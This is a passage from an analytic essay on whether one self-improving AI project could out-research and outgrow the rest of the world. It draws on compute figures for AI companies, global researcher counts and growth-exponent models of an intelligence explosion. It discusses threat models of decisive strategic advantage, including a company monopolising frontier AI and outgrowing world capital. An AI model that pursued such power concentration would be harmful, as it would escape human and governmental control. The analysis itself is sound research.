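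The comparison between humans and chimpanzees can't settle this, because they differ in both mind and culture. Vinding says humans are set apart by learning language, learning from others and cooperating, but this helps Yudkowsky's case, since all three depend on having a human brain. A change in individual minds made possible everything that society later built. It doesn't follow that another such change is possible, and Vinding may be right that the biggest one has already happened.

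Vinding's isolated human is also a poor model for an AI. A person raised alone has no culture, while a modern language model learns from an enormous amount of what people have written. The researcher Vadim Kosoy pointed out in a comment under Sotala's essay that an advanced AI would start with humanity's accumulated knowledge. It would still lack knowledge that nobody has written down.

### Can an AI learn what nobody wrote down?

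According to Vinding, most of what keeps the economy going is know-how that workers can't fully explain, such as how to turn the knobs on an oil rig or read a face. Newcomers have to learn it by trial and error. In the passage that Sotala quotes, Vinding concludes that any system must work with this know-how to expand the economy and can't simply replace it.

Sotala found the argument compelling but thought that AI progress had already weakened it by 2017. He replied that unwritten knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, which was becoming one of AI's strengths. Vinding had used face recognition as an example, but computers were already better at it than people. DeepMind's AI had made power use at Google's data centres 15% more efficient, although engineers had already optimised them heavily. AI then needed about ten million labelled examples to match people at a task, but Sotala expected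 companies to collect them. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said the company might ask Google to install extra sensors where its system lacked information. Sotala also expected businesses to rebuild themselves around AI, making the old know-how unnecessary as well as easier to learn.

The evidence since then mostly supports Sotala for work that people do on computers. AI research relies heavily on unwritten skill, such as guessing why a training run failed or which experiment is worth trying. Yet by Chan and colleagues' figures, AI does about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision. But this is a favourable case for Sotala, because programmers leave a record of nearly everything they do, and their employer holds it. An oil-rig worker leaves much less of a record, and an AI company would need someone else's permission to use it.

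Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter a start-up called Noeri, which has raised $110 million to build AI that keeps learning after its release from the private data of separate organisations. Noeri wants many small AI systems, each fitted to a particular place or problem, instead of one system that knows everything. Its technical aim fits Sotala's prediction, since an AI that learns on the job can pick up what nobody wrote down, while its business plan fits Vinding's because the knowledge stays with many owners. Strauss (2026) argues more generally in *Where Does Intelligence Reside?* that AI needs markets and specialised producers, drawing on the economists Adam Smith and Allyn Young.

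Sotala seems right that AI can learn unwritten skills, but learning them takes access, which a single AI project has to buy or persuade people to give. But the project doesn't need every skill in the economy. A company that buys chips benefits from the chipmaker's know-how without learning to make chips. Vinding's argument shows that an AI would have to trade for a long time. Whether it could take the lead in research while trading is a separate question, best answered by looking at the AI companies.

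### What AI companies do

AI companies buy or rent most of their hardware from others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, some of which are also competitors. SpaceX, for example, has its own AI lab but rents computers to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so there is plenty to rent.

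The companies then divide this computing power between two jobs. One is serving customers, which brings in money. The other is research, including experiments and the training of new models. This is close to the choice in Hoffman's model, and Epoch AI and its other estimates give a rough idea of how the companies make it:

| | Research and training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | More than half (about $5 billion) | Less than half |
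| OpenAI, 2025 | About half (about $9 billion, projected) | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% ($4.1 billion) | About 40% ($2.7 billion) |

The dollar figures for OpenAI's research come from an Epoch AI analysis of its model training. The figures for Anthropic come from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, which relies on projections that the news site The Information reported in December 2025. The estimates don't agree exactly, and Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that 40% of OpenAI's computing power serves users. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments and other research, and less for the final training runs of the models it released.

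OpenAI's even split in 2025 matches the result of Hoffman's model when software and hardware matter equally. The match may be a coincidence, since OpenAI also serves many people who pay nothing, and its investors pay for some of its machines. But both companies are far from Hall's accountant, which does no research, and just as far from an AI that works only on itself.

More recent figures for Anthropic don't show the split. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra, an investor research site, cautions that this expense includes more than the cost of serving customers.

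The filing does show how closely trade and self-improvement are now linked. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, but the $131 billion it has in hand from investors covers only about a sixth of that, so the self-improvement plan depends on selling a great deal to customers.

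### Buying the chips and keeping the research

Most of Hall's argument doesn't apply to a company that buys its chips and keeps its research private. He showed that an AI shouldn't cut itself off, and such a company hasn't. His advice to buy improvements instead of making them also assumes that someone sells improvements at least as good as one's own. That is true for a follower, but the company with the best methods has nobody to buy better ones from, so it has to do its own research to stay ahead. Its closest rivals may have discoveries it lacks, but they can keep those private too.

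Selling to customers takes up machines that could be doing research, but so far this looks worthwhile. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Half of the 2025 capacity is more than all of the 2024 capacity, so OpenAI would have had fewer machines for research a year later if it had stopped selling in 2024 and put every machine it had into research. Investors funded part of this growth, but they were investing in a company with customers.

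Trade does carry risks for the company. A supplier can raise its prices or keep its best chips for its own lab, and some customers work for rivals. How much those rivals can learn from using the company's model depends on how much the company keeps secret and how easily the model can be copied. These risks could shrink a leader's advantage, but they don't support Hall's conclusion that an AI doing its own research must fall further and further behind.

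A company might still stop trading at some point. Yudkowsky compares an AI that sells its discoveries to Stephen King, who gains more by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it to himself. This holds when a discovery is worth little to its owner and a lot to everyone else combined. At the other extreme, he imagines a trick that leads to superintelligence within five seconds. Nobody who understood it would sell it, even for a billion dollars, because using it would be worth far more. Between these extremes, a company should move machines from serving customers to research whenever an hour of computing is worth more to the company than customers will pay for it.

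If AI research were close to that point, the share of computing power going to research should be rising. At OpenAI, that share fell between 2024 and 2025, even though spending on research computing nearly doubled. The most likely reason is that demand from users grew even faster. OpenAI apparently still found it worthwhile to give customers a larger share of its computing power.

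## How much research would one AI have to outpace?

In Tomasik's version of the objection, the AI competes with the whole world economy and its 7 billion people. Most of those people do no research, so a fairer count includes only those who do.

### Twelve million researchers

The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), using UNESCO data, gives 1,486 researchers per million people in 2023, up from 1,141 in 2015. With about 8.1 billion people in the world, that is roughly 12 million full-time researchers, counting part-timers as fractions. Their number grew by 4.4% a year over that period, so the world now adds about half a million researchers a year.

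In these statistics, the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts managers and engineers who design or oversee research and development (R&D) as researchers, along with scientists. Researchers make up 68% of the R&D workforce in its average member country. If the same were true worldwide, adding technicians and support staff would bring the total to nearly 18 million. The pool relevant to Hanson's argument is arguably larger still, because he thinks many small insights come from people who build and use tools in their ordinary work. Science, engineering and computing professionals make up about 7% of employment in OECD countries, compared with about 1.1% for researchers.

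Estimates of R&D spending differ mainly because they use different prices. The OECD (2026) estimates that world spending may have reached $3.8 trillion in 2024, with about $1 trillion each from the United States and China. *End of Year Edition* (2025), by Bonaglia, Rivera León and colleagues at the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), gives $2.87 trillion for the same year, but in 2015 prices. Xinhua's *AI reshapes innovation investment as deep-science startups boom* (2026) reports that WIPO expects $3.4 trillion in 2026, after inflation-adjusted growth of just over 3.3% in 2025.

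Even a leading AI company's spending is small compared with these totals: the $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2025 is about 0.25% of the OECD's figure for world research spending in 2024.

### Three pools

Frontier AI researchers, who work on the most capable models, are much harder to count, and there seems to be no published figure. The closest substitute is staff numbers at the leading companies, which Epoch AI's *AI companies* database collects from company statements and news reports. Epoch AI warns that these numbers aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's includes support staff, while similar staff at Google may work outside its AI division. The forum post *Trends in economic inputs to AI* adds that market research firms often give higher numbers than news reports do.

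Total staff is also becoming a worse guide to the number of researchers. Epoch AI's *AI lab job postings* found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions in about a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

Rough guesses still show how much the choice of pool matters. Suppose 10,000 people work on frontier AI software, 500,000 work on AI and chips together, and one AI project's research effort equals that of 100,000 people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses 100,000 as an illustrative starting population, but for all the world's AI researchers, not one project's.

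| Pool | Human researchers | The project's effort, compared with the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI software | 10,000 (guess) | 10 times as large |
| AI and chips | 500,000 (guess) | One fifth |
| All research | 12 million | 1/120 |

The project easily outnumbers the people working on frontier software but falls far short of the number of researchers worldwide. Both comparisons would hold even if either guess were wrong by a factor of three.

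How much research an AI would have to outpace depends on what it is supposed to achieve. A project only has to out-research other AI projects to lead in AI, not researchers in unrelated fields such as cancer. It would have to replace most of the world's 12 million researchers to manage without the rest of the world. A decisive strategic advantage would probably require an amount in between, since the project would need a lead in weapons and a few other technologies, but not in every field.

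### Winning the smallest pool first

The table suggests an obvious reply to the objection, which is that the AI doesn't have to outpace everyone at once. It can first put all its effort into AI software, where it faces the fewest researchers, and then use what it gains to compete in fields with more of them.

In the example, the project needs to grow 120-fold to match all the world's researchers. It can do this on the chips it already has if its software becomes 120 times more efficient without losing ability, which takes about seven doublings of efficiency. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to run AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. At that pace, the project would need a little over two years, even if AI did nothing to speed up the process.

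However, chips, energy and experiments all belong to the larger pools. Better software gives the project more or smarter AI researchers, but no new factories or power stations. Its experiments also compete with those researchers for the same chips. In other fields the delays are mostly physical, so more thinking cannot make a five-year drug trial finish in a month.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower wherever experiments are slow or expensive. They reply that overall progress is an average, so great advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for a standstill in medicine. AI researchers could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing and designing the experiments that remain.

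The point about averages works for their question of how fast technology as a whole will advance, but it doesn't help a project that needs something in particular. If the project has run out of chips, a century of progress in pure mathematics won't supply them. The point about better-designed experiments is more useful here because it also applies to chipmaking.

The project can also buy or rent its chips, as AI companies already do. It therefore benefits from chip companies' research, but so do rivals that buy from the same companies. Slow progress in chips and energy would probably hold back all AI projects by similar amounts. That would slow takeoff but do little to stop one project from pulling ahead of the others.

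### From chips to researchers

The effort of 100,000 people need not come from 100,000 copies of an AI. A simple way to count is

$$\text{research effort} = \text{copies} \times \text{speed} \times \text{quality}$$

Speed and quality here are relative to a human researcher. For example, 40,000 copies that work five times as fast as a person but get half as much out of each hour of thought are equivalent to 100,000 human researchers.

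AI companies don't seem to publish how many copies of their AIs they could run for research, so any estimate has to start from their chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's computing power at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Anthropic had significantly less computing power, but probably more than a million H100-equivalents.

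Suppose OpenAI used a quarter of those chips to run AI researchers and the rest for customers, training and experiments. That would be 425,000 chips. The next step is the uncertain one. A large model needs several chips just to hold it, but once loaded, those chips can run many copies at the same time. The number of copies per chip could therefore be well below one or well above it:

| Copies per chip (assumed) | Copies doing research |
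|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42,500 |
| 1 | 425,000 |
| 10 | 4.25 million |

These estimates range from about a three-hundredth to about a third of the number of human researchers in the world. The true figure changes with every new model, and companies can run fewer copies and let each one think longer.

Quality is the hardest of the three factors to measure, and it can matter more than numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, and "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves, tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted, and Kasparov won. Another ten thousand voters would probably not have changed the result. But chess favours a lone genius more than research does, because the world could play only one move at a time, whereas researchers can divide up their problems.

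A single quality score also hides failures at particular steps. If an AI does nine tenths of a project brilliantly but can't do the remaining tenth, it has to wait for a person, and running more copies doesn't remove that wait.

### Does AI research effort grow 500 times faster?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the size of the human pool will soon matter very little. By their estimate, AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour, while total research effort, still mostly human, grows by less than 5% a year. They reach this figure in a few steps:

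1. The computing power used to train the largest models grows about 4.5 times a year.
2. Better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of given ability about threefold a year. Together, these two trends multiply "effective" training computing by more than 10 a year.
3. The cost of running a model of given ability falls roughly in line with this, so the same chips can run about 10 times as many copies each year.
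4. The stock of computing available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year.
5. Multiplying the last two gives 25 times as much AI labour each year.

In their calculation, the number of human researchers grows by at most about 4% a year. Growing 25-fold is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times 4%, and they round this down to "more than 500". UNESCO's newer growth rate of 4.4% gives a ratio of about 545.

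Dividing one percentage growth rate by the other exaggerates the difference when one of them is so high. AI labour, growing 25-fold a year, doubles about every two and a half months, while the number of human researchers, growing at 4% a year, doubles in about 18 years. Measured by doubling times, AI labour is growing about 80 times as fast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research effort would still grow far faster than before. That is true if this means growth falls from 2,400% a year to 24%. But if it means each doubling takes 100 times as long, AI labour would grow by only 3.3% a year, which is slower than the human research workforce grows now.

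The third step is the weakest. Its main evidence is that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in late 2022, fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in under three years. However, prices include profit margins, and the models were compared on only one multiple-choice test. The paper also gives a theoretical reason, but its footnote on language models implies that halving the cost of running one takes four times as much effective training compute, not twice as much. If so, a tenfold increase in effective training compute cuts running costs only about threefold, and AI labour grows about 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold, which is still very fast.

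Some of the assumptions make the estimate too low. It treats all progress as extra copies of equally able researchers, but companies can also use progress to build smarter ones. It leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, which MacAskill and Moorhouse say could raise the growth to 75 times a year. The leading companies may also be adding computing faster than the fourth step assumes, since Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page, updated in November 2026.

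Fast growth in AI research makes little difference while AI does only a small share of the world's research, but once that share is noticeable, continued fast growth would soon take AI past the human total. If AI effort started at 100,000 researcher-equivalents and grew 25-fold a year, it would pass 10 million in about 17 months. Even in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, where AI effort grows fivefold a year, this would take less than three years.

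### Why a million copies aren't a million researchers

Research effort measures what goes into research, and progress usually rises more slowly than effort. When more people work on a problem at once, more of them try the same idea, and some can't start until others finish. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect, and a common way to write it is

$$\text{rate of progress} \propto (\text{research effort})^{\lambda}$$

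If λ (lambda) is 1, there is no waste and doubling the effort doubles the progress. If λ is one half, progress scales with the square root of effort, so 100 times the effort gives 10 times the progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use three quarters, which they call conservative.

| Increase in effort | λ = 1 | λ = 3/4 | λ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| 10,000 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
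| 1 million times | 1 million | 32,000 | 1,000 |

On the square-root rule, a million equally good copies achieve as much as one researcher working a thousand times as fast. Speed is more effective because a fast researcher finishes one step before starting the next and never duplicates its own work. A hundred copies at human speed make 10 times the progress of one, while a single copy working 100 times as fast makes 100 times the progress, at least until it has to wait for an experiment. Copies and speed therefore aren't interchangeable for progress, although the formula for research effort treats them as if they were.

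AI copies might waste less effort than human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, which attributes about half of the apparent waste to a fall in average ability as the workforce grows, because the most talented people tend to go into research first. Copies of an AI are all equally able. They also share the same blind spots, though, so a million copies of one model may be more likely than a million different people to try the same wrong idea. A company could reduce this risk by giving copies different instructions or by training several models.

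Returns also diminish because easy discoveries tend to come first and later ones need more work. With both effects in their model, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of normal progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or to double roughly every year. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold, which would bring more than three centuries of progress.

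That margin depends heavily on the form of the equation. In a footnote, they credit the economist Phil Trammell with an alternative in which progress rises with the logarithm of effort, because researchers run out of tasks they can do in parallel. Ten million times the effort then makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast, even if discoveries never get harder. They admit that under this model their case "no longer seems clear". Research effort has never grown ten-million-fold in a decade, so past data can't show which equation is right at that scale.

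The rest of the world also duplicates work, so its greater numbers give it less of an advantage than the innovation-race objection suggests. Suppose a secretive project has a hundredth of the research effort of everyone else combined who is working on the same problem. Under the square-root rule, it makes a tenth as much progress as they do.

This helps the project least if it tries to outpace the smallest pool of researchers first. A million copies all working on AI software are much more likely to repeat each other's experiments than twelve million people spread across every field of science. In the earlier example, a project with ten times the effort of all human researchers in frontier AI would make only about three times as much progress.

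### The rivals have copies too

The 500-times argument compares all AI with all people, while the innovation-race objection is about one AI against everyone else, including everyone else's AI. If $A$ is the research effort of all AI systems, $H$ is that of all humans, and one project owns a share $s$ of the AI effort, then the project's share of all research is

$$\frac{sA}{A+H}$$

Suppose the project runs a fifth of the world's AI researchers, and AI researchers together have just begun to do as much research as humans. The project then does 10% of all research. A year later, after AI effort has grown 25-fold, it does about 19%. After another year of the same growth, it does almost 20%. Human researchers by then contribute a negligible share, but the project never passes 20% because its rivals run the other four fifths of AI researchers and are growing just as fast.

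That race is much easier than the original one because the project faces a world four times its size rather than a million times. To get ahead of the rest combined, it would need better AI than its rivals, a growing share of the world's computing, or a greater willingness to use that computing for research.

One company's share of the world's computing could grow for a while. If Anthropic's computing grew fourfold a year, in line with its spending, and the world's grew 2.5-fold, its share would rise by 60% a year. At that rate, a company that started with 5% would have more than half after five years. But it would need customers or investors to pay for all that computing, and the other companies would have to let it take that much of the total.

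The project could pull ahead much faster by devoting a larger share of its computing to AI research. Suppose it has a fifth of the world's AI computing and devotes half of that to AI research, while everyone else devotes only a tenth of theirs. The project then uses 10% of the world's AI computing for AI research, and its rivals together use 8%. Its lead would depend on its rivals not raising their share. Google and Meta own roughly a third of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI, and they divide it between frontier AI, cloud customers and other uses. If they saw a rival pulling ahead, they could move a large part of it to AI research without building any new chips.

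## When can a self-improving project outgrow a larger rival?

To pull ahead of a larger rival, a project has to grow at a higher percentage rate. It might manage this just by being ahead, if better AI makes the next improvement come sooner. Growth models express the idea in one equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

Suppose a project's research capability $A$ grows according to $dA/dt = kA^p$, where $k$ sets the overall pace and the exponent $p$ determines whether a lead widens. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate, $kA^{p-1}$. When $p$ is 1, this rate doesn't depend on $A$, so all projects grow exponentially at the same rate. More capable projects grow more slowly in percentage terms when $p$ is below 1 and faster when it is above 1.

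### A race between a leader and a follower

Suppose a leader starts at 2 and a follower at 1. They have the same $k$, and neither learns anything from the other. For any $p$ except 1, a project that starts at $A_0$ reaches

$$A(t) = \left(A_0^{\,1-p} + (1-p)kt\right)^{1/(1-p)}$$

Measuring time as $kt$ avoids having to choose a pace.

| Growth exponent | Time ($kt$) | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
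| 0.5 | 4 | 11.7 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |

With an exponent of 0.5, the follower nearly catches up without copying anything. With an exponent of 2, the leader's capability goes to infinity at $kt = 0.5$. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The equation must stop being accurate before then, but it could still fit well over a wide range of capabilities.

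The innovation-race objection concerns a leader with many rivals. Suppose the rest of the world consists of three followers, each starting at 1, and $p$ is 2. If the followers work separately, the leader starts behind their combined total of 3, catches up at $kt = 0.25$, and has 5 to their 4.3 by $kt = 0.3$.

If the followers pool their research from the start, they grow like a single project that begins at 3. By $kt = 0.3$ they reach 30, while the leader is at 5. Accelerating growth therefore favours the largest pool, which may be the rest of the world. The pooling has to be fairly complete, though, because two of the three followers together would only match the leader.

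An exponent slightly above 1 doesn't help a leader much. The next table shows how much the leader has to grow before its lead over a single follower widens from 2:1 to 6:1.

| Growth exponent | Growth the leader needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5-fold |
| 1.5 | 12-fold |
| 1.2 | About 200-fold |
| 1.1 | About 23,000-fold |
| 1 or less | The lead never widens |

In this model, growth accelerates if and only if $p$ exceeds 1. Who wins the race also depends on how far $p$ exceeds 1 and how much room for improvement remains.

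### Where the exponent comes from

Ord derives the growth equation from a standard economic model of research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

In this version, $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given set of chips can do. $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. As before, $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated work and is at most 1. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

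If people do the research, $L$ doesn't depend on $A$. But once AI does all of it, the amount of labour is the computing power used for research, $C$, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Substituting $L = CA$ gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

so that $k = \delta C^{\lambda}$ and $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$.

Growth accelerates when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, meaning the extra AI labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Since $\lambda$ can't exceed 1 and $\beta$ is positive, $p$ must be below 2 in this model, so the race with an exponent of 2 is more lopsided than any the model allows.

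Chips also matter more than software here, because the percentage growth rate is $\delta C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$ and the exponent on chips is larger. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is a half, so $p$ is 1.5. A leader has software twice as good as a rival's, but the rival has three times as many chips. The rival's software catches up when both reach about 3.2 times the rival's starting level, at which point the leader's has improved by only 60%. The rival then has three times the leader's research labour.

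Like MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, the model counts extra AI researchers but not smarter ones, so Ord calls it a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The same arithmetic would apply to national economies if AI and robots could do nearly all work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and its growth could accelerate. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly, but the consequences would be large if it did.

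If two countries are on the same accelerating growth path and one has 50% more output, the larger one is about 14 years ahead at a growth rate of 3% a year. It stays 14 years ahead, but once both economies double every two years, that lead amounts to seven doublings, making the larger economy 128 times the size of the smaller one.

Trade makes this much harder for a single country. Countries that trade with each other share many of the inputs to growth, so they behave somewhat like the followers who pool their research. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can cut everyone else off without being outgrown.

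The United States might pass that threshold by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, helped by the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between the two would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of world output. By the same calculation, China's share would rise from a fifth to two thirds.

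Britain's history is thin evidence of how easily a country can pass half of world output, because after four centuries Britain still produced only 8%. A bloc is more plausible, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

Even then, no country makes everything it needs. To produce advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover how the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. But if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with 60% of the total would still have 60%, and very fast growth would soon make up the loss.

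But the losses need not be equal. Suppose that country loses two thirds of its output, while the others, who can still trade with each other, lose only one third. Its share drops from 60% to 43%, and it becomes the smaller pool. If everyone could foresee this, the threat to stop trading would also be less useful in negotiations. Separating gradually would probably reduce its output less, but it would give the others time to prepare. They could also copy the leader's technology, unless the leader made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop them.

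Members of a bloc might also turn on each other. If 51 out of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this might prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. A shared ideology or binding commitments could still hold a bloc together. A national government can usually stop half of its own economy from breaking away.

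A country that outgrew the rest of the world still might not have a decisive strategic advantage. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet their nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dominating either. A much larger economic lead might eventually produce technology that defeats nuclear deterrence. It might also let a country claim most of the energy and materials in space, which could make a temporary lead permanent. Both possibilities are much more speculative than the growth arithmetic.

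### Could one company do it?

A company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying up most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's best mental labour, but economic output also requires factories, vehicles and power stations, which other people would own. The world's productive capital is worth roughly $400 trillion, so the company couldn't simply buy half of it.

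To outgrow a larger rival, a self-improving project would have to build machines that build more machines. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion worth of them, more than the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing, and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If the machines double every month, it ends up with $512 trillion worth and has overtaken everyone else.

A six-month lead and $250 billion of machines seem more realistic. To match the world's capital in that time, the company would have to double its machines about every 17 days. If it doubled them once a month, it would have $16 trillion of machines after six months, or about 4% of the world's capital.

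Soon after AI can do all mental work, a doubling time of around a year looks more plausible than one of a month. That time could be much shorter if the company's AI first became far superhuman through software improvements alone and then designed better robots and factories. The company would still want help from existing manufacturers such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and work with the second AI company instead. Governments could also step in at any point.

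All this makes it unlikely that a company would outgrow the world, though surprisingly few of the numbers rule it out. A company would find it easier than a country in one respect, because a single management can refuse sales that help rivals, whereas a government would have to stop many competing firms from making them.

### Are the returns high enough?

The best-known attempt to measure whether AI research passes the threshold is Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The paper examines what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed.

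A self-improving project speeds up if each doubling of its software's efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more. In one example, an AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, the doubling after that takes four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it arrives in a month and a half, and each later one takes less time still. If that pattern continued, the number of doublings would grow without limit as the eight-month mark approached.

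Eth and Davidson summarise this with a number they call $r$, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Ord uses the letter $r$ for the growth exponent, but the two quantities differ. If software grows as $R^r$, where $R$ is all the research done so far, and AI adds to $R$ in proportion to how good the software is, then

$$p = 2 - \frac{1}{r}$$

This ignores duplicated work. Both $r$ and the growth exponent have a threshold of 1, but an $r$ of 2 corresponds to an exponent of only 1.5, and an $r$ of 0.5 corresponds to an exponent of 0.

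Most available estimates of $r$ come from Epoch AI's studies of particular kinds of software. The last row is Eth and Davidson's rough calculation from the median speed of improvement across many algorithms.

| Field | $r$ | Implied growth exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming (a common optimisation method) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Learning by trial and error, with less data | 1.6 | 1.4 |
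| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | 1.75 |

The image-recognition figure is the most relevant to modern AI, and its plausible range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. It rests on a count of people who published in the field, a crude measure of research effort. It also reflects the computing power needed to train a system, but the feedback loop depends partly on the computing power needed to run one.

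Eth and Davidson think these figures leave out a good deal of progress, such as better use of tools and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency, so they estimate that $r$ is around 1 to 4. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had ever more chips and the AI researchers in their scenario would not. This range corresponds to a growth exponent of 0 to 1.5. At the bottom of the range, a leader's advantage shrinks, while at the top it triples by the time the leader has grown 12-fold. They think there is a 30% to 60% chance that software progress would accelerate on fixed hardware if nobody intervened.

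In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad thinks that such growth assumptions need much stronger support, partly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. He also cites Moore's law, since research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

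Chip research still had high returns despite its 18-fold fall in productivity. Chipmakers needed 18 times the research effort to keep up the same pace, which is just over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of the result, and Eth and Davidson estimate an $r$ of 5 to 7 for hardware. This estimate may be too high, because factories also improved through practice and scale. Still, ideas can get much harder to find while the returns stay well above the threshold. If better chips had been doing the chip research, their progress would probably have accelerated.

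Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. Ord's discussion of Elo shows why the shape of these gains depends on the scale. An Elo rating is essentially a logarithm, so as it rises steadily, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither the rating nor the odds measures how much research an AI can do, which is what matters for the feedback loop.

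### Chips, experiments and the work that won't speed up

All the estimates above come from periods when computing power was growing quickly. Perhaps the extra chips produced most of the progress, because they let researchers run more and larger experiments. In that case, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, or work on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools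 for existing models.

These are good reasons to expect some progress on fixed chips, but they don't show that progress would accelerate. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the workarounds could themselves slow research down. They also suggest that past researchers may have relied on easy discoveries at each new scale of computing, which would run out if the scale stopped growing.

A single slow step can limit a whole process. Thorstad notes that if nine tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole gets at most ten times faster. Jones (2025) lists such bottlenecks as one of three factors that determine how much AI can accelerate a field, along with the share of research tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them. A tenfold speed-up in AI research would be enormous, but after that, extra AI labour would achieve nothing until someone automated the slow step. Until then,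 $\lambda$ in the research equation would be zero and the growth exponent would be $1 - \beta$, which is below 1.

If experiments are the main limit, whoever owns the most chips has the advantage. That is bad for a small project with brilliant software, the kind of leader that early takeoff stories imagined. It is less of a problem for a company that already has a large share of the world's computing power.

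The number of researchers who can usefully work at once is also limited. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Today's engineers, using today's tools, can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes no matter how many of them join the team, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next. Research can absorb more workers only as people or AIs invent better ways to divide up the work and combine the results.

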